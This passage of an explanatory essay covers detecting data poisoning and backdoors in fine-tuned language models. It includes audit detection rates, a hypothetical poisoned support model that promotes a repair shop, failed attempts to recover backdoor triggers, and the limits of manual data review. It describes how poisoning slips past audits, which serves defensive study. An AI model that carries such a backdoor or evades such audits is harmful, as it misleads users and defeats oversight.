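| Poisoned models that passed as clean when the target task wasn't on the list | 100 of 108 |

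The audit was much better at finding strong attacks than weak ones, which is preferable because weak attacks do less harm. Attacks that used fewer poisoned examples were harder to find. Even when the researchers specified which task the second stage should examine, it detected only 15 of the 36 models with 10 poisoned examples and 25 of the 36 with 50.

The repair-shop attack would probably go undetected. To catch it, the company would have to put questions about cracked screens on the list, and the shop would have to appear in at least 60% of the answers. If the dataset also contains 200 honest answers on the subject, the model might name the shop only about a fifth of the time. A fine-tuned support model also uses many words that the original doesn't, such as the company's own product names. In the study, harmless words learned in fine-tuning caused the recurring false alarms.

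A manual test would do better in this case. If the shop's name appears in a fifth of the model's answers about cracked screens, someone who asks twenty such questions has a 99% chance of seeing it at least once. The company could ask twenty questions on each of its main support topics and search the answers for the names of outside businesses. Like the reviewers' written checklist, this test finds only the kinds of poison someone has thought to look for.

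Backdoors are harder to find because the tester doesn't know the trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and tried to recover the triggers without seeing the training data. Three methods that search for a trigger by gradually adjusting the input never recovered one, though they found other inputs that made the models misbehave. Ranking about 24,000 candidate words by their effect did identify the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list.

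Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably reveals every backdoor. But they noticed that many poisoned models became easier to jailbreak in general, which could warn an auditor that something is wrong even if the trigger stays hidden. Most of their models were trained on data that was 10% poisoned, and it is unclear whether the same sign would appear at 0.1%.

### A sensible minimum or false assurance

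The case for manual controls is strongest for small datasets, where all three together take a day or two. Even if nobody ever attacks, the reviewer will find ordinary mistakes. With a very small dataset, the reviewer can read everything instead of sampling. One person could read a training set the size of the one in *PoisonForge* in 17 hours.

Critics reply that people will take a clean review as proof that the data is safe. The concern is reasonable. If the reviewer reads 200 of the 2,000 changes, would recognise any poison and finds none, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 30 of the changes are poisoned. If the reviewer would recognise only 14% of poisoned changes, that limit rises to about 210. An attack may need fewer than 30. A manager who hears "we checked the data by hand" is unlikely to know this, and may cancel other precautions as a result.

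The strength of this objection depends on what the records contain. The labellers' results support it for images, but the evidence for text is thinner. Thota and Nilizadeh call manual inspection unreliable, but they base this on an assumption about how well attackers write and did not measure it. A support manager with a list of approved partners also has an advantage over the students who read film reviews, because she can check a claim against the list instead of judging how it sounds.

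Both sides are right about different datasets:

| | Manual controls are a sensible minimum | Manual controls alone give false assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Up to a few thousand new or changed records per run | More than the team can read |
| Source | Staff and contractors whose names are in the log | The open web, anonymous users, datasets adopted whole |
| Content | Text with claims that a reader can check | Images, and patterns that no single record shows |
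| Stakes | A bad answer costs a refund or a complaint | A bad answer could injure someone or open a security hole |

No amount of manual reading can adequately check web data. Every page in a new crawl is an addition, so the log can't narrow down which pages to read. Automated filtering is the only way to examine that much text, but the NSA calls it "a best-effort endeavor". The access list and the log are still worth having, because they protect the stored copy from later tampering.

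Many real datasets have features from both sides of the table. A hospital might fine-tune a model on 3,000 answers about medication, all written by its own pharmacists. The size, source and content suit manual controls, but one wrong dose could kill a patient. The hospital should have a second pharmacist read every record, which takes about 50 hours, and then test the finished model's advice on each drug before anyone relies on it.

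The electronics company is in a similar but less serious position. Its stakes are low and its text is easy to check, but it buys records from writers it has never met. It can reasonably rely on manual controls if someone reads the contractor's whole batch each time. If it reads only a random 200 of the 50,000 records, it should not tell customers that it has checked its data for poisoning.

A developer can avoid most of the false assurance by reporting what it did: "We read 200 of the 2,000 records that changed, and in tests our reviewer recognised 18 of 20 planted examples." A customer can work out from this how much poisoned data the review could have missed.
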